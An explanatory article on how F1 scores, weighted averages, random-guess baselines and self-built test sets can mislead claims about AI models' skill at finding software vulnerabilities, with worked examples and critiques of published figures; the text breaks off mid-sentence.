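# Weighted F1 and self-built test sets in claims that one AI model beats another at finding software vulnerabilities

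## How finding software flaws is scored

Companies and researchers often compare how well AI models find security flaws in software, and often report the result as an F1 score, which combines the share of the flaws a model found with the share of its reports that were right. In June 2026 the security company Semgrep reported in *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) that GLM-5.2 had scored 39% F1 on Semgrep's own test, while Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic, had scored 32%. GLM-5.2 is a model that China's Zhipu AI publishes for anyone to download. Headlines about national rivalry followed, including Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) and OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*, a digest of a Wall Street Journal story.

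### Flaws, detectors and test sets

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, includes weak procedures and internal controls, but the tests here deal only with code. In an example from Semgrep, a web application looks up a user's record by the number in the web address and sends it back without checking that the person asking owns the record. Any logged-in user can change the number and read someone else's data. Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. It is hard for both rule-based tools and language models to spot because the flaw is a missing check, not a dangerous command in the code.

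A detector is anything that examines code and reports vulnerabilities in it. Some detectors are static analysers, programs that check code against a set of rules without running it. Others are language models that answer a question about a single function, or agents, which are models that open files, run searches and choose where to look next. A detector returns either a verdict on one piece of code or a list of findings, each with a location and usually an explanation.

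Scoring a detector requires knowing the right answers beforehand. A test set is a collection of code for which those answers have already been decided. In a self-built test set, the same party decides the answers and reports the result, as Semgrep did in June 2026. There are good reasons to build one. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, assembled theirs at Airbnb from bug bounty reports, penetration tests and tickets from the company's own engineers. They argue that public benchmarks miss the flaws that dominate one company's code, such as gaps in its in-house permission system. But outsiders can seldom inspect such data, so they must take both the choice of flaws and the correctness of the answers on trust.

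### The four outcomes

The example used throughout is an invented test set of 1,000 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable and 950 are safe. A function is a named block of code that does one job. Detector A checks all 1,000 and reports 100 as vulnerable. Of those 100, 30 are vulnerable and the other 70 are safe.

| | Vulnerable (50) | Safe (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported (100) | 30 true positives | 70 false positives |
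| Not reported (900) | 20 false negatives | 880 true negatives |

A true positive (TP) is a real flaw that the detector reported, and a false negative (FN) is a real flaw that it missed. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a safe item that the detector reported as vulnerable, and a true negative (TN) is a safe item that it did not report. Every score below is calculated from these four counts.

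- **Prevalence** is the share of items in a collection that are vulnerable: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN). Here it is 50 / 1,000, or 0.05.
- **Precision** is the share of reported flaws that are real: TP / (TP + FP). Detector A has 30 / 100, or 0.30.
- **Recall** is the share of the real flaws in the test set that the detector reported: TP / (TP + FN). Detector A has 30 / 50, or 0.60.
- **False alarm rate** is the share of safe items that the detector reported as vulnerable: FP / (FP + TN). Detector A has 70 / 950, or about 0.074.

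Precision and the false alarm rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false positives, but precision is calculated over all of a detector's reports and the false alarm rate over all safe functions. Seventy per cent of Detector A's reports are wrong, yet it flags only about 7% of safe functions, because safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones by 19 to 1.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes precision as reflecting whether the findings are trustworthy, and recall as reflecting whether important problems are going unnoticed. A security team spends its time reading false alarms when precision is low, and ships flaws it believes it has looked for when recall is low.

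### F1 and what it leaves out

Vulnerable-class F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, counted for the vulnerable items only:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Detector A, F1 is 2 × 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.40, while the ordinary average of 0.30 and 0.60 is 0.45. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two numbers, and it falls further below the ordinary average as they move apart. Suppose a very cautious detector reports only one of the 1,000 functions and is right. Its precision is 1.00 and its recall is 0.02. The ordinary average is 0.51, but F1 is about 0.04, which is a fairer score for a tool that missed 49 of the 50 flaws.

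Writing F1 in terms of the four outcomes brings out a less obvious property. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The reciprocal of precision is (TP + FP) / TP and that of recall is (TP + FN) / TP, so the sum is (2TP + FP + FN) / TP, and therefore

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

With Detector A's counts this is 60 / (60 + 70 + 20), again 0.40. The formula does not include true negatives. If the test set had 9,000 more safe functions and Detector A flagged none of them, its false alarm rate would fall from 7.4% to 0.7%, but its F1 would still be exactly 0.40.

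Whether that is a defect depends on the use. Powers (2015) severely criticizes the score in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, but grants that it is "not unreasonable" for someone who cares about only one class. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, reply in effect that such cases are rare in classification, since even with a cancer test, which is meant to find sick people, correctly clearing healthy people matters too. Code review looks more like the cancer test, because most code is safe and a detector's behaviour on safe code largely determines whether people keep using it.

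Christen and colleagues also object that very different detectors can have the same F1. In their example, two classifiers both score 0.769, one with precision 0.942 and recall 0.650, the other with precision 0.654 and recall 0.933. In the invented test set, a detector that finds only 15 of the 50 flaws, with 10 false alarms, has precision 0.60 and recall 0.30, the reverse of Detector A, and its F1 is also 0.40. It would suit a small team with little time for false alarms, whereas Detector A would suit a team most worried about missing flaws. Christen and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports an F-measure should also report the precision and recall behind it.

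Precision estimates the chance that a given report is right, and recall estimates the chance that the detector catches a given flaw. F1 is not a share of anything, so an F1 of 0.40 does not mean that the detector is right 40% of the time. Christen and colleagues offer a measure that is easier to interpret, F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN). Detector A's F* is 30 / 120, or 0.25, which means that a quarter of the functions that are vulnerable or reported are both. F* always ranks detectors in the same order as F1.

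These oddities make more sense given that the score comes from document retrieval. In *Evaluation*, a chapter of the textbook *Information Retrieval*, Van Rijsbergen (1979) wanted one number for how well a search system served a person looking for documents. He compared the set of relevant documents with the set the system retrieved, counted the documents that were in only one of them, and divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. For Detector A, the mismatches are 20 missed flaws and 70 false alarms, and the sizes add up to 50 + 100, which gives 90 / 150, or 0.60. Van Rijsbergen called this quantity E, and F1 is 1 − E. Leaving out the irrelevant documents that were not retrieved was an advantage, because a library has too many of them to count and they don't interest the person searching. The name dates from 1992, when organisers of a conference on extracting information from text adopted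 the measure. By one account that Christen and colleagues quote, the letter F was chosen by accident, because someone had been looking at a different function in the same book.

Van Rijsbergen also included a weight, β, for users who value recall and precision unequally. The "1" in F1 means that β equals 1 and the two count the same. With β = 2, for a user who considers recall twice as important as precision, Detector A scores 0.50 and the cautious detector with 15 finds scores 0.33. With β = ½, Detector A scores 0.33 and the cautious detector 0.50. A headline that one model "beats" another on F1 therefore depends on weighting recall and precision equally, a choice that the people who wrote the headline have probably never considered.

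### Labelling code and searching for flaws

"Vulnerability detection" is the name of two different tasks, and they do not yield the same scores.

In labelling, the tester gives the model one piece of code at a time, usually a function, and the model labels it "vulnerable" or "safe". The invented test set works this way. Every item has a right answer and gets a verdict, so all four counts and every score defined above can be calculated, provided that the test set contains both vulnerable and safe code. Some test sets contain only one kind. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) describes an evaluation on vulnerable functions alone. Without safe code there can be no false alarms, so precision is always 1.0, as the paper notes, and F1 depends only on recall. If Detector A were tested on just the 50 vulnerable functions, it would find the same 30 flaws,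 but its F1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.75.

In a search test, the model receives a whole codebase and returns a list of findings. In Semgrep's test, for example, models looked for IDORs in real open-source applications, and the company scored their lists against a set of flaws it already knew about. Such a test has no count of true negatives, because nobody has divided the codebase into items that are each either vulnerable or safe. The unit could be a line, a function, a web address or a path through several files, and each choice would give a different total. Agents also skip much of the code, and it would be odd to credit an agent with a correct verdict on a file it never opened. *Antaeus* (2026), which presents a system for finding logic flaws across a repository, reports that the competing agents in its experiments inspected only some of the functions.

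F1 can still be calculated, because it doesn't use true negatives. If Detector A had searched a codebase and returned 100 findings, 30 of them matching a list of 50 known flaws, its F1 would again be 0.40, but its false alarm rate would be undefined.

| Score | Labelling | Searching |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Yes | Only if someone judges every finding |
| Recall | Yes | Only against a list of known flaws |
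| Vulnerable-class F1 | Yes | Yes, with both of those limits |
| False alarm rate | Yes | No |
| Prevalence | Yes | No |

The limits in the right-hand column are serious. A finding that is missing from the list may be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody had recorded. Scoring also needs a matching rule, which defines whether a finding counts as a known flaw if it names only the right file, or whether it must also name the right line and cause. A generous rule raises both precision and recall.

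Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri measure only recall. In their search task, the agent gets the repository as it stood just before engineers fixed a known flaw, and a second model judges whether anything the agent reported would have dealt with that flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, succeeding in 69% of 49 cases. *Antaeus* reports recall and the number of false positives separately. Its system recovered 20 of 35 flaws when it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the strongest competitor recovered 13. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, measured recall and false alarms on different code. They tested eleven tools on 265 known vulnerabilities for recall, then ran tools on 24 live open-source projects and modules to count false alarms. They sampled 6,442 warnings from the live projects and had an AI agent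 label them, with people checking a portion. They judged that there were enough false alarms to hinder practical use.

Li and colleagues also warn that results on single functions may not reflect how a tool behaves on a full project. Even a smaller change of task can alter the ranking. When Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri asked agents to review the code change that introduced a flaw, instead of searching the repository for it, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Sonnet 4.6, though only after a round of prompt tuning and with wide margins of error.

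### The harness

A model cannot open a repository on its own, so it runs in a harness, which is software that supplies it with code and tools and reads its answers. The harness controls which files the model sees, how many attempts it gets, and what happens to an answer that is not in the expected form. Semgrep has a harness that lists an application's endpoints (the addresses where it accepts requests) and points the model at each one. The only two models that ran in this harness took the top two places in Semgrep's results, and Semgrep concluded that the harness mattered more than the model. An F1 score therefore measures the combination of a model, a harness and a prompt. If two models ran in different harnesses, the gap between their scores cannot by itself show which model is better.

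### The order of checks

A reader can start with three checks that need only the published figures. The first is which F1 the paper reports, because weighted F1, an average that includes the safe class, can look excellent while F1 for the vulnerable class is poor. The second is to compare the result with the random baseline, the score a rule would get without looking at the code. The third is to recalculate precision for real software, where flaws are usually much rarer than in a test set.

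The next step, which takes longer, is to inspect the test set. For a labelling test, the reader can check where the labels came from and how many are wrong. A searching test raises the questions of who compiled the list of known flaws and what the matching rule was. If the scores still seem reliable, the reader can ask whether the gap between the two models is larger than chance would produce on a test of that size, and whether both ran in comparable harnesses. The last question is what the result shows about cyber capability, since finding a flaw is only one part of attacking or defending a system.

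## Finding out which F1 was reported

Two papers may report F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.40 for the same detector's verdicts on the same code. In a labelling test, F1 can be calculated for the safe functions as well as the vulnerable ones, and researchers combine the two scores in several ways, often without saying which. This problem is mostly absent from search tests such as Semgrep's, which have no true negatives and therefore no safe-class F1, though a tester may still average F1 over projects or flaw types.

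### Four scores with one name

To calculate F1 for the safe class, treat "safe" as the answer the detector is looking for. Detector A's 90 errors count as before, and only the number of correct answers changes, from 30 to 880:

Safe-class F1 = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) = 1,760 / 1,850 = 0.951

Papers use the name F1 for any of these four scores:

- **Vulnerable-class F1** is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the score defined earlier.
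- **Macro F1** is the average of each class's F1, every class counted equally. With two classes it is (vulnerable-class F1 + safe-class F1) / 2.
- **Weighted F1** is the average of each class's F1, each class counted in proportion to its number of items. With two classes it is prevalence × vulnerable-class F1 + (1 − prevalence) × safe-class F1.
- **Micro F1** adds up the counts of all the classes before applying the formula: 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN).

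Some tests have more than two classes, such as one for each type of flaw. With K classes, macro F1 is the mean of the K class F1 scores. Weighted F1 is Σ (nᵢ / N) × F1ᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of items in class i and N is the number in the whole test set.

Micro F1 equals accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, as long as each item has exactly one label. Each right verdict is a true positive for one class. Each wrong verdict counts twice, as a false positive for the class the detector named and as a false negative for the class it should have named. With C right verdicts and E wrong ones, micro F1 is therefore 2C / (2C + E + E), or C / (C + E). Detector A has 910 right verdicts out of 1,000, so both its micro F1 and its accuracy are 0.910. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves the same result by showing that micro precision and micro recall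 are equal.

However, micro F1 equals accuracy only if the calculation includes every class, according to *Metrics and scoring* in the documentation for scikit-learn, a Python library that researchers use to calculate such scores. If a tester leaves out the safe class in a two-class test, micro F1 equals the vulnerable-class F1.

### Three detectors, two rankings

Detector B reports fewer functions than Detector A. It reports 15, of which 10 are vulnerable and 5 are safe. The third column below is for a program that never reports anything.

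| | Detector A | Detector B | Silent program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found (of 50) | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong verdicts (of 1,000) | 90 | 45 | 50 |
| Vulnerable-class F1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Safe-class F1 | 0.951 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.924 | 0.943 | 0.926 |
| Micro F1 (accuracy) | 0.910 | 0.955 | 0.950 |

Weighted F1 reverses the ranking of A and B. A company selling Detector A could correctly advertise an F1 of 0.40 against B's 0.31, while a company selling Detector B could correctly advertise a weighted F1 of 0.943 against A's 0.924. Weighted F1 also ranks a detector that flags nothing above one that finds 60% of the flaws.

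This happens because 95% of the weight falls on the safe class, whose F1 depends almost entirely on the total number of wrong verdicts. The silent program makes 50 errors, one for each flaw it misses. Detector A finds 30 of those flaws but raises 70 false alarms, so it makes 40 more errors than the silent program. A security team might gladly accept that trade, but weighted F1 ranks detector A below the silent program. Accuracy puts all three in the same order as weighted F1 does.

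### What the majority answer scores

Nobody needs to run the silent program to know its weighted F1. Let m be the share of items in the largest class, and suppose a program gives that class as its answer every time. Its recall for the class is 1, because it never misses a member. Its precision is m, because that is the share of its answers that are right. Its F1 for the class is therefore 2m / (1 + m). Every other class has an F1 of 0, since the program never names it. Multiplying the one non-zero score by its weight, m, gives

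Weighted F1 of the majority answer = 2m² / (1 + m)

With m = 0.95, this is 1.805 / 1.95, or 0.926, as in the table. The formula holds for any number of classes, but other guessing rules, such as a coin flip, need different formulas.

The weighted F1 earned by always giving the more common answer varies widely between real collections of code. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses nine sets of C functions. In the set from the messaging program Pidgin, 29 of 8,641 functions are vulnerable, so a program that always answers "safe" would have a weighted F1 of 0.995. In one of the sets from the video software FFmpeg, slightly more than half of the 9,769 functions are vulnerable, and always answering "vulnerable" would give 0.34. A weighted F1 of 0.90 would therefore be excellent on that FFmpeg set, but on the Pidgin set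 it would be worse than always answering "safe".

Guo and colleagues also object to accuracy because, if one item in 100 is vulnerable, a model that labels everything secure is 99% accurate and useless. They cite a model with a reported accuracy above 60% that missed 70% of the vulnerable code. They recommend precision, recall and F1 instead, where F1 is the score for the vulnerable class. Switching from accuracy to weighted F1 would change very little.

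### A misunderstanding in print

Weighted F1 does not correct for class imbalance, although some researchers take the word "weighted" to mean that it does. In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) included a task that required models to recognise 43 types of flaw in BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions. For this task they reported weighted precision, recall and F1, which they said "ensure that majority classes do not dominate the evaluation". In the same passage they note that the weights are typically proportional to class frequency, which makes the biggest class count most. Macro F1 would have done what they describe, because it counts every class equally.

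Sun and colleagues paired each of 8,636 vulnerable functions with its repaired version, which served as a non-vulnerable example. If the repaired functions form a single class, as the description implies, that class carries half the weight and the 43 flaw types share the other half. Always answering "not vulnerable" would then score 50% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 0.33. The five models working alone had accuracies between 51.8% and 53.5% and weighted F1 scores between 0.478 and 0.495. The models had learned something, but less than a reader would infer from those F1 scores by assuming that each flaw type counted equally.

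Even without a non-vulnerable class, common flaw types can largely determine weighted F1. Suppose a test has 100 flaws, of which 80 belong to one common type and the rest to ten rare types with two flaws each. A model that always answers with the common type has a weighted F1 of 0.71 and a macro F1 of 0.08. A second model recognises all 20 rare flaws and half of the common ones, and spreads its 40 mistakes evenly over the rare types. It has a weighted F1 of 0.63 and a macro F1 of 0.52. Weighted F1 therefore ranks the first model higher, although that model recognises none of the ten rare types.

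In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) also adopted weighted F1 "to address class imbalance", but they were evaluating severity ratings rather than detection. They gave six language models the written descriptions of more than 31,000 publicly recorded vulnerabilities and asked for the eight ratings that make up a standard severity score, such as attack complexity, which can be Low or High. A weighted average is easier to defend here because every item is a real vulnerability and no class means "nothing to report".

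A weighted F1 score is still hard to interpret without a baseline. The correct attack complexity is Low for 83.85% of the vulnerabilities, so always answering "Low" gives a weighted F1 of 0.765. Jafarikhah and colleagues report the accuracy of that rule but not its F1. Five of the six models have a published F1 of 0.77 or 0.78, and all five are less accurate than the rule. The sixth, GPT-5, is more accurate than the rule by less than one percentage point, and its published F1 of 0.82 has a separate problem, discussed below.

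### When weighting by frequency is reasonable

Weighted F1 is a reasonable choice when each class should matter in proportion to its frequency. The scikit-learn developers point out that classes are often not equally important, and that macro averaging then gives too much influence to a rare class, on which performance is typically low. If one flaw type appears twice in a test set and another appears 800 times, macro F1 gives them the same weight, so one lucky answer on the rare type can noticeably change the score.

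That assumption holds if the user wants to tell all the classes apart, if the mix of classes in the test resembles the mix in use, and if a mistake does about the same harm whichever class it concerns. A team that sorts confirmed vulnerabilities by type, to send each to the right engineers, might meet all three conditions. Most of the vulnerabilities it handles are of common types, so it can reasonably care most about those. Flaw detection falls far short of the last condition. Safe functions are numerous, but a detector's main purpose is to find flaws, and missing one may do far more harm than spending a few minutes on a false alarm.

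Even where the assumption holds, Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. Opitz's review checks common scores for five properties, such as whether random guessing has a known ceiling, and weighted F1 has only one, which is that it distinguishes between classes. It behaves much like accuracy but is harder to interpret. It does penalise a constant answer more than accuracy does. For attack complexity, always answering "Low" scores 0.765 on weighted F1 and 0.839 on accuracy. But a reader who knows the accuracy of a constant answer can allow for it when comparing models.

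Opitz also proves that weighted F1 can rise after a mistake, which is an odd property for a measure of skill. If a model correctly labels all 10 flaws of one type and always confuses two other types with each other, and those types have 45 flaws each, its weighted F1 is 0.100. If the test set then gains an eleventh flaw of the first type and the model gets it wrong, the score rises to 0.104, because the type the model handles well now has more weight. This can happen only when weighted F1 is below 0.5, so it does not explain the high scores in published claims.

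Weighted F1 and macro F1 are identical when all classes are the same size, such as on a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, but neither is the vulnerable-class F1.

### Two formulas for macro F1

Even the term "macro F1" is ambiguous. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. The first, which they call "averaged F1", is the formula given above. It calculates F1 for each class and then averages the scores. The second, "F1 of averages", averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.

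For Detector A, the average precision is (0.300 + 0.978) / 2 = 0.639 and the average recall is (0.600 + 0.926) / 2 = 0.763, so the F1 of averages is 0.70 instead of 0.68. Detector B's F1 of averages is 0.69 instead of 0.64. Detector A's lead shrinks from 0.03 to less than 0.01 only because the averaging is done before computing F1 instead of after.

Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1 and that the gap can approach 0.5. The gap is widest when one class has high precision and low recall while another has the reverse. In one of their examples, both classes have an F1 of about 0.02, yet the F1 of averages is 0.505. The two formulas can also rank classifiers differently. In another example, the classifier with the stronger bias towards one class has a higher F1 of averages than the other classifier (0.55 versus 0.50) but a lower averaged F1 (0.48 versus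 0.49).

Opitz and Burst also generated 1,000 sets of 1,000 items each, with the same 95% to 5% class split as the invented test set, and labelled them at random. Averaged F1 never went much above 0.41, while the F1 of averages reached about 0.56. A reader who expects guessing to score 0.5 could therefore mistake random labels for a modest success. They recommend averaged F1, which scikit-learn calculates, and ask researchers at least to say which formula they used.

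Opitz examined 42 papers on classification contests in language processing, where macro F1 was the most common score, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula. One team of contestants reported that it had trained and checked its model without knowing that the organisers used the other of the two macro F1 formulas.

### Recovering the counts

When a paper gives an F1 without naming the average, its evaluation code may show which one was used. By default, scikit-learn's *f1_score* function returns the F1 of the class labelled 1. That is normally the vulnerable class, but if the tester had used 1 for "safe", Detector A's F1 would be 0.951. Older code may have used a different default. An early version of the documentation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, lists weighted averaging as the default for tests with more than two classes, so a researcher could have reported weighted F1 without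 choosing it.

Some papers reproduce scikit-learn's standard report, which has a row for each class and rows for the macro and weighted averages. The relevant F1 is in the row for the vulnerable class. The last column, "support", gives the number of items in that class.

If there is only a line of overall scores, the numbers themselves often reveal the average:

- **Recall equals accuracy.** A class's recall is its number of right answers divided by nᵢ, and its weight is nᵢ / N. The product is right answers divided by N, and adding these up over all classes gives accuracy. Weighted recall is therefore always the same number as accuracy. In the BigVul results of Sun and colleagues, the two columns match in every row.
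- **F1 is outside the range between precision and recall.** The F1 of a single class cannot be, but the scikit-learn developers warn that a weighted F1 can. Detector B's weighted precision is 0.945, its weighted recall is 0.955, and its weighted F1 is 0.943, lower than both.
- **F1 is higher than the ordinary average of precision and recall.** This is impossible for a weighted F1. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average, and what is true for every class is true for the weighted total.

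The last test exposes an error in the figures of Jafarikhah and colleagues. For attack complexity, they give GPT-5 a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.82. If the precision and recall are weighted averages, weighted F1 can be at most about 0.79. Their table also gives Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 the same precision, recall and F1 on all eight ratings, although the models' accuracies differ by up to 8.6 percentage points. Weighted recall has to equal accuracy, so models with different accuracies can't have the same weighted recall, and somebody probably copied one model's figures into the other's rows.

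When there are two classes of known size, a reader can often also work out the counts for all four outcomes. Suppose a paper on the invented test set reports a precision of 0.944, a recall of 0.910 and an F1 of 0.924, with no further explanation. The harmonic mean of 0.944 and 0.910 is 0.927, so these are not the scores of a single class, and no set of counts fits the macro formulas. If the averages are weighted, the recall is also the accuracy, so the detector gave 910 right verdicts and 90 wrong ones. If it found t flaws, it missed 50 − t and raised 40 + t false alarms. Of the values of t from 0 to 50, only 30, 31 and 32 give the reported F1, and of these only 30 gives the reported precision. These are Detector A's results, and its F1 for the vulnerable class is 0.40.

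Fazekas and Kovács (2023) turned this kind of search into a general method in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. The method tries the possible combinations of true positives and true negatives and keeps those that reproduce all the published scores after rounding. In their example, with 1,000 positive items, 6,000 negative ones and three scores given to four decimal places, only two combinations fit, and they differ by a single true negative. If the published accuracy is changed from 0.6801 to 0.6811, none fits. When no combination fits, either the scores or the assumed class sizes must be wrong, but a match is weaker evidence because another kind of average might fit too. The method is available as a Python package, and *mlscorecheck* (2023) reports that an earlier version helped to identify systematic flaws affecting more than 100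 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images.

Three averages are not enough to determine the counts for 43 flaw types. Working backwards is also much harder when the scores are averages over several rounds of testing, and the method of Fazekas and Kovács does not handle F1 averaged this way.

It does work on another part of Sun and colleagues' results, where they used the ordinary vulnerable-class F1. The test code came from ReVeal, a collection of functions from the Chromium browser and Debian's Linux kernel, roughly a tenth of which are vulnerable. The model CodeLlama-7B had an accuracy of 88.96%, a precision of 42.77%, a recall of 29.82% and an F1 of 35.14%. All four figures fit a test set of 2,274 functions, 228 of them vulnerable, with 68 flaws found and 91 false alarms. Sun and colleagues then applied boosting, which trains a series of models, each concentrating on the errors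 of the one before. The new scores fit 95 flaws found and 169 false alarms. Sun and colleagues say they averaged repeated runs, so these counts may not come from any single run, but they reproduce all eight published figures.

On ReVeal, boosting raised the vulnerable-class F1 from 0.351 to 0.386, so Sun and colleagues present it as an improvement. Weighted F1, calculated from the same counts, fell from 0.881 to 0.871. If they had used weighted F1 for ReVeal, as they did for BigVul, they would have reported that boosting made this model worse.

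## Computing what guessing would score

Detector A's vulnerable-class F1 was 0.40, while guessing would have scored less than 0.10 on the same functions. On a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, a coin flip would score 0.50, and 0.40 would be below that. The score from guessing depends on the prevalence of vulnerable functions and on how often the guessing rule reports a flaw.

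### The expected F1 of a random guess

Suppose a program picks a share q of the items at random and reports them as vulnerable. A test set of N items with prevalence p contains pN flaws, and the program makes qN reports. Since it picks blindly, flaws are as common among its reports as in the whole test set, and on average it finds pqN of them. The denominator of the F1 formula, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of reports plus the number of flaws. Therefore

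Expected F1 = 2pqN / (qN + pN) = 2pq / (p + q)

This expression is exact if the program always makes the same number of reports, and a close approximation if it decides independently at random for each item. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derives the same expression from counts.

The program's expected precision is p however much it reports, and its expected recall is q. Reporting more raises recall and costs nothing in precision, so F1 keeps rising until the program flags everything. At that point q = 1 and

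Best random F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

| Prevalence | Coin flip (q = 0.5) | Flag everything (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 10% | 0.167 | 0.182 |
| 25% | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 100% | 0.667 | 1.000 |

Detector A's score is about four times the best random score at 5% prevalence, but flagging everything would match it on a test set where a quarter of the functions are vulnerable. Prevalence varies even more across real collections. Flagging everything would score 0.007 on the Pidgin functions that Guo and colleagues used, and about 0.67 on their most balanced FFmpeg set. An F1 of 0.50 would therefore be far above what guessing would score on the Pidgin functions, but it would be no evidence of skill on the FFmpeg set. Without the class sizes, a reader can't tell whether an F1 score is better than guessing.

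By the same formula, flagging everything as vulnerable would have scored 0.18 on the ReVeal test set. CodeLlama-7B's earlier result of 0.351 is about twice that, so the model had learned something.

### Tests that contain only vulnerable code

When every item is vulnerable, flagging everything earns a perfect F1 of 1.0. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, which included no safe functions, drew on 509 known flaws in C, C++ and Python projects. It tested four lower-cost models on each function alone, then with the functions it calls, then with the functions that call it. Given only the function, Gemini 3 Flash scored an F1 of 0.993 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.988, both slightly below the score for flagging everything.

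The weakest result shows how much F1 overstates performance on such a test. GPT-4.1 Mini was given 204 vulnerable C functions together with the functions they call, and it flagged 104, just over half. Its F1 was 0.675, and a coin flip would have scored 0.667.

When given only the function's code, the same model had flagged 76% of the C functions. The paper treats the drop to 51% as a loss of accuracy caused by the extra context. But the context may have made the model less likely to answer "vulnerable" for any function, which would have reduced false alarms on safe code. Only a test that includes safe functions could distinguish the two explanations.

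The models' explanations are better evidence of skill. A reviewer graded a sample of them by hand, and Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly named the flaw's type, location and cause for 243 of 251 functions. Guessing without reading the code could not produce that result, although the models may have seen some of these publicly documented flaws in training.

### The best guess as a minimum

Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information about individual items maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything, however rare positives are. This follows because, when a classifier gives each item an accurate probability, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half the best F1 it can reach. For example, a classifier that knows only that 5% of functions are vulnerable gives every function a probability of 0.05. Its best F1 is 0.095, so its cutoff is just under 0.048 and it flags every function.

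They saw the consequences in a collection of medical articles, for which a system had to choose among 26,853 subject labels. If the system lost the information to recognise a rare label, tuning it for macro F1 made it assign that label frequently, which they call "far from desirable". A company that tunes a weak flaw detector for vulnerable-class F1 faces the same incentive, because the score can rise while the tool overwhelms its users with false alarms.

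The best way to guess depends on the score. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for finding it. The method calculates the expected score of every program that flags a random sample of fixed size, from no items to all of them, and takes the highest. For vulnerable-class F1 the result is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of items that are vulnerable, and for accuracy it is the share of the larger class. *The optimal input-independent baseline for binary classification* (Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues, 2023) proves that no rule that ignores the input can get a higher expected score, as long as the items are in random order and the score does not depend on that order.

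On eight public datasets, van de Bijl and colleagues found F1 baselines ranging from 0.209 for a bank's marketing data to 0.629 for heart disease records. Their text mistakenly lists 0.629 for the bank data as well, about three times the correct baseline.

Van de Bijl and colleagues regard the baseline as a minimum requirement for any new model, and failure to reach it as a major warning sign. In the journal version of their paper (2024), they tested five standard methods on the heart disease records. The F1 baseline for the test portion's class sizes was 0.735. A decision tree scored 0.727 and a nearest-neighbour method 0.710, so they concluded that neither should be used.

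That verdict seems too harsh. Both methods had a balanced accuracy (explained below) of about 0.72, where guessing scores 0.50, so they had clearly learned something. A useful vulnerability detector can also score below the F1 baseline. Suppose half of a test set is vulnerable, and a detector finds half of the flaws and flags only 5% of the safe functions. Ten of every eleven reports are correct, and many security teams would be happy with it. Its F1 is 0.645, which is lower than the 0.667 for flagging everything. So an F1 below the baseline gives no evidence of skill, and the reader has to look for that evidence in precision and recall.

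A score slightly above the baseline is also hard to interpret. In *The Dutch Scaler Performance Indicator*, Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2025) ask how much a classifier has learned if its F1 is 0.90 and the baseline is 0.89. They calculate what blend of the best guesser and a near-perfect "oracle" would get the same score. Users can set the oracle's error rate above zero, for example to allow for wrong labels, but they then have to defend that assumption.

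### Four meanings of "random"

A company that reports weighted F1 can choose a baseline that suits its claim. The table shows the approximate weighted F1 scores of four guessing rules on the invented test set.

| Rule | Vulnerable-class F1 | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| Flip a coin | 0.091 | 0.373 | 0.627 | 0.500 |
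| Flag 5% at random | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Never flag | 0 | 0.487 | 0.926 | 0.950 |

A company whose model has a weighted F1 of 0.92 can truthfully announce that it beats random guessing by 29 points, if "random" means a coin flip. The model's lead is only 1.5 points over a program that knows the class sizes and flags 5% of functions at random, and it scores lower than a program that never reports anything. The company could claim the largest lead, more than 91 points, by comparing the model with the rule at the top of the table.

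The best guess for vulnerable-class F1 is the worst for weighted F1, so a baseline calculated for one score is useless for the other. For a program that flags a share q at random, weighted F1 is approximately

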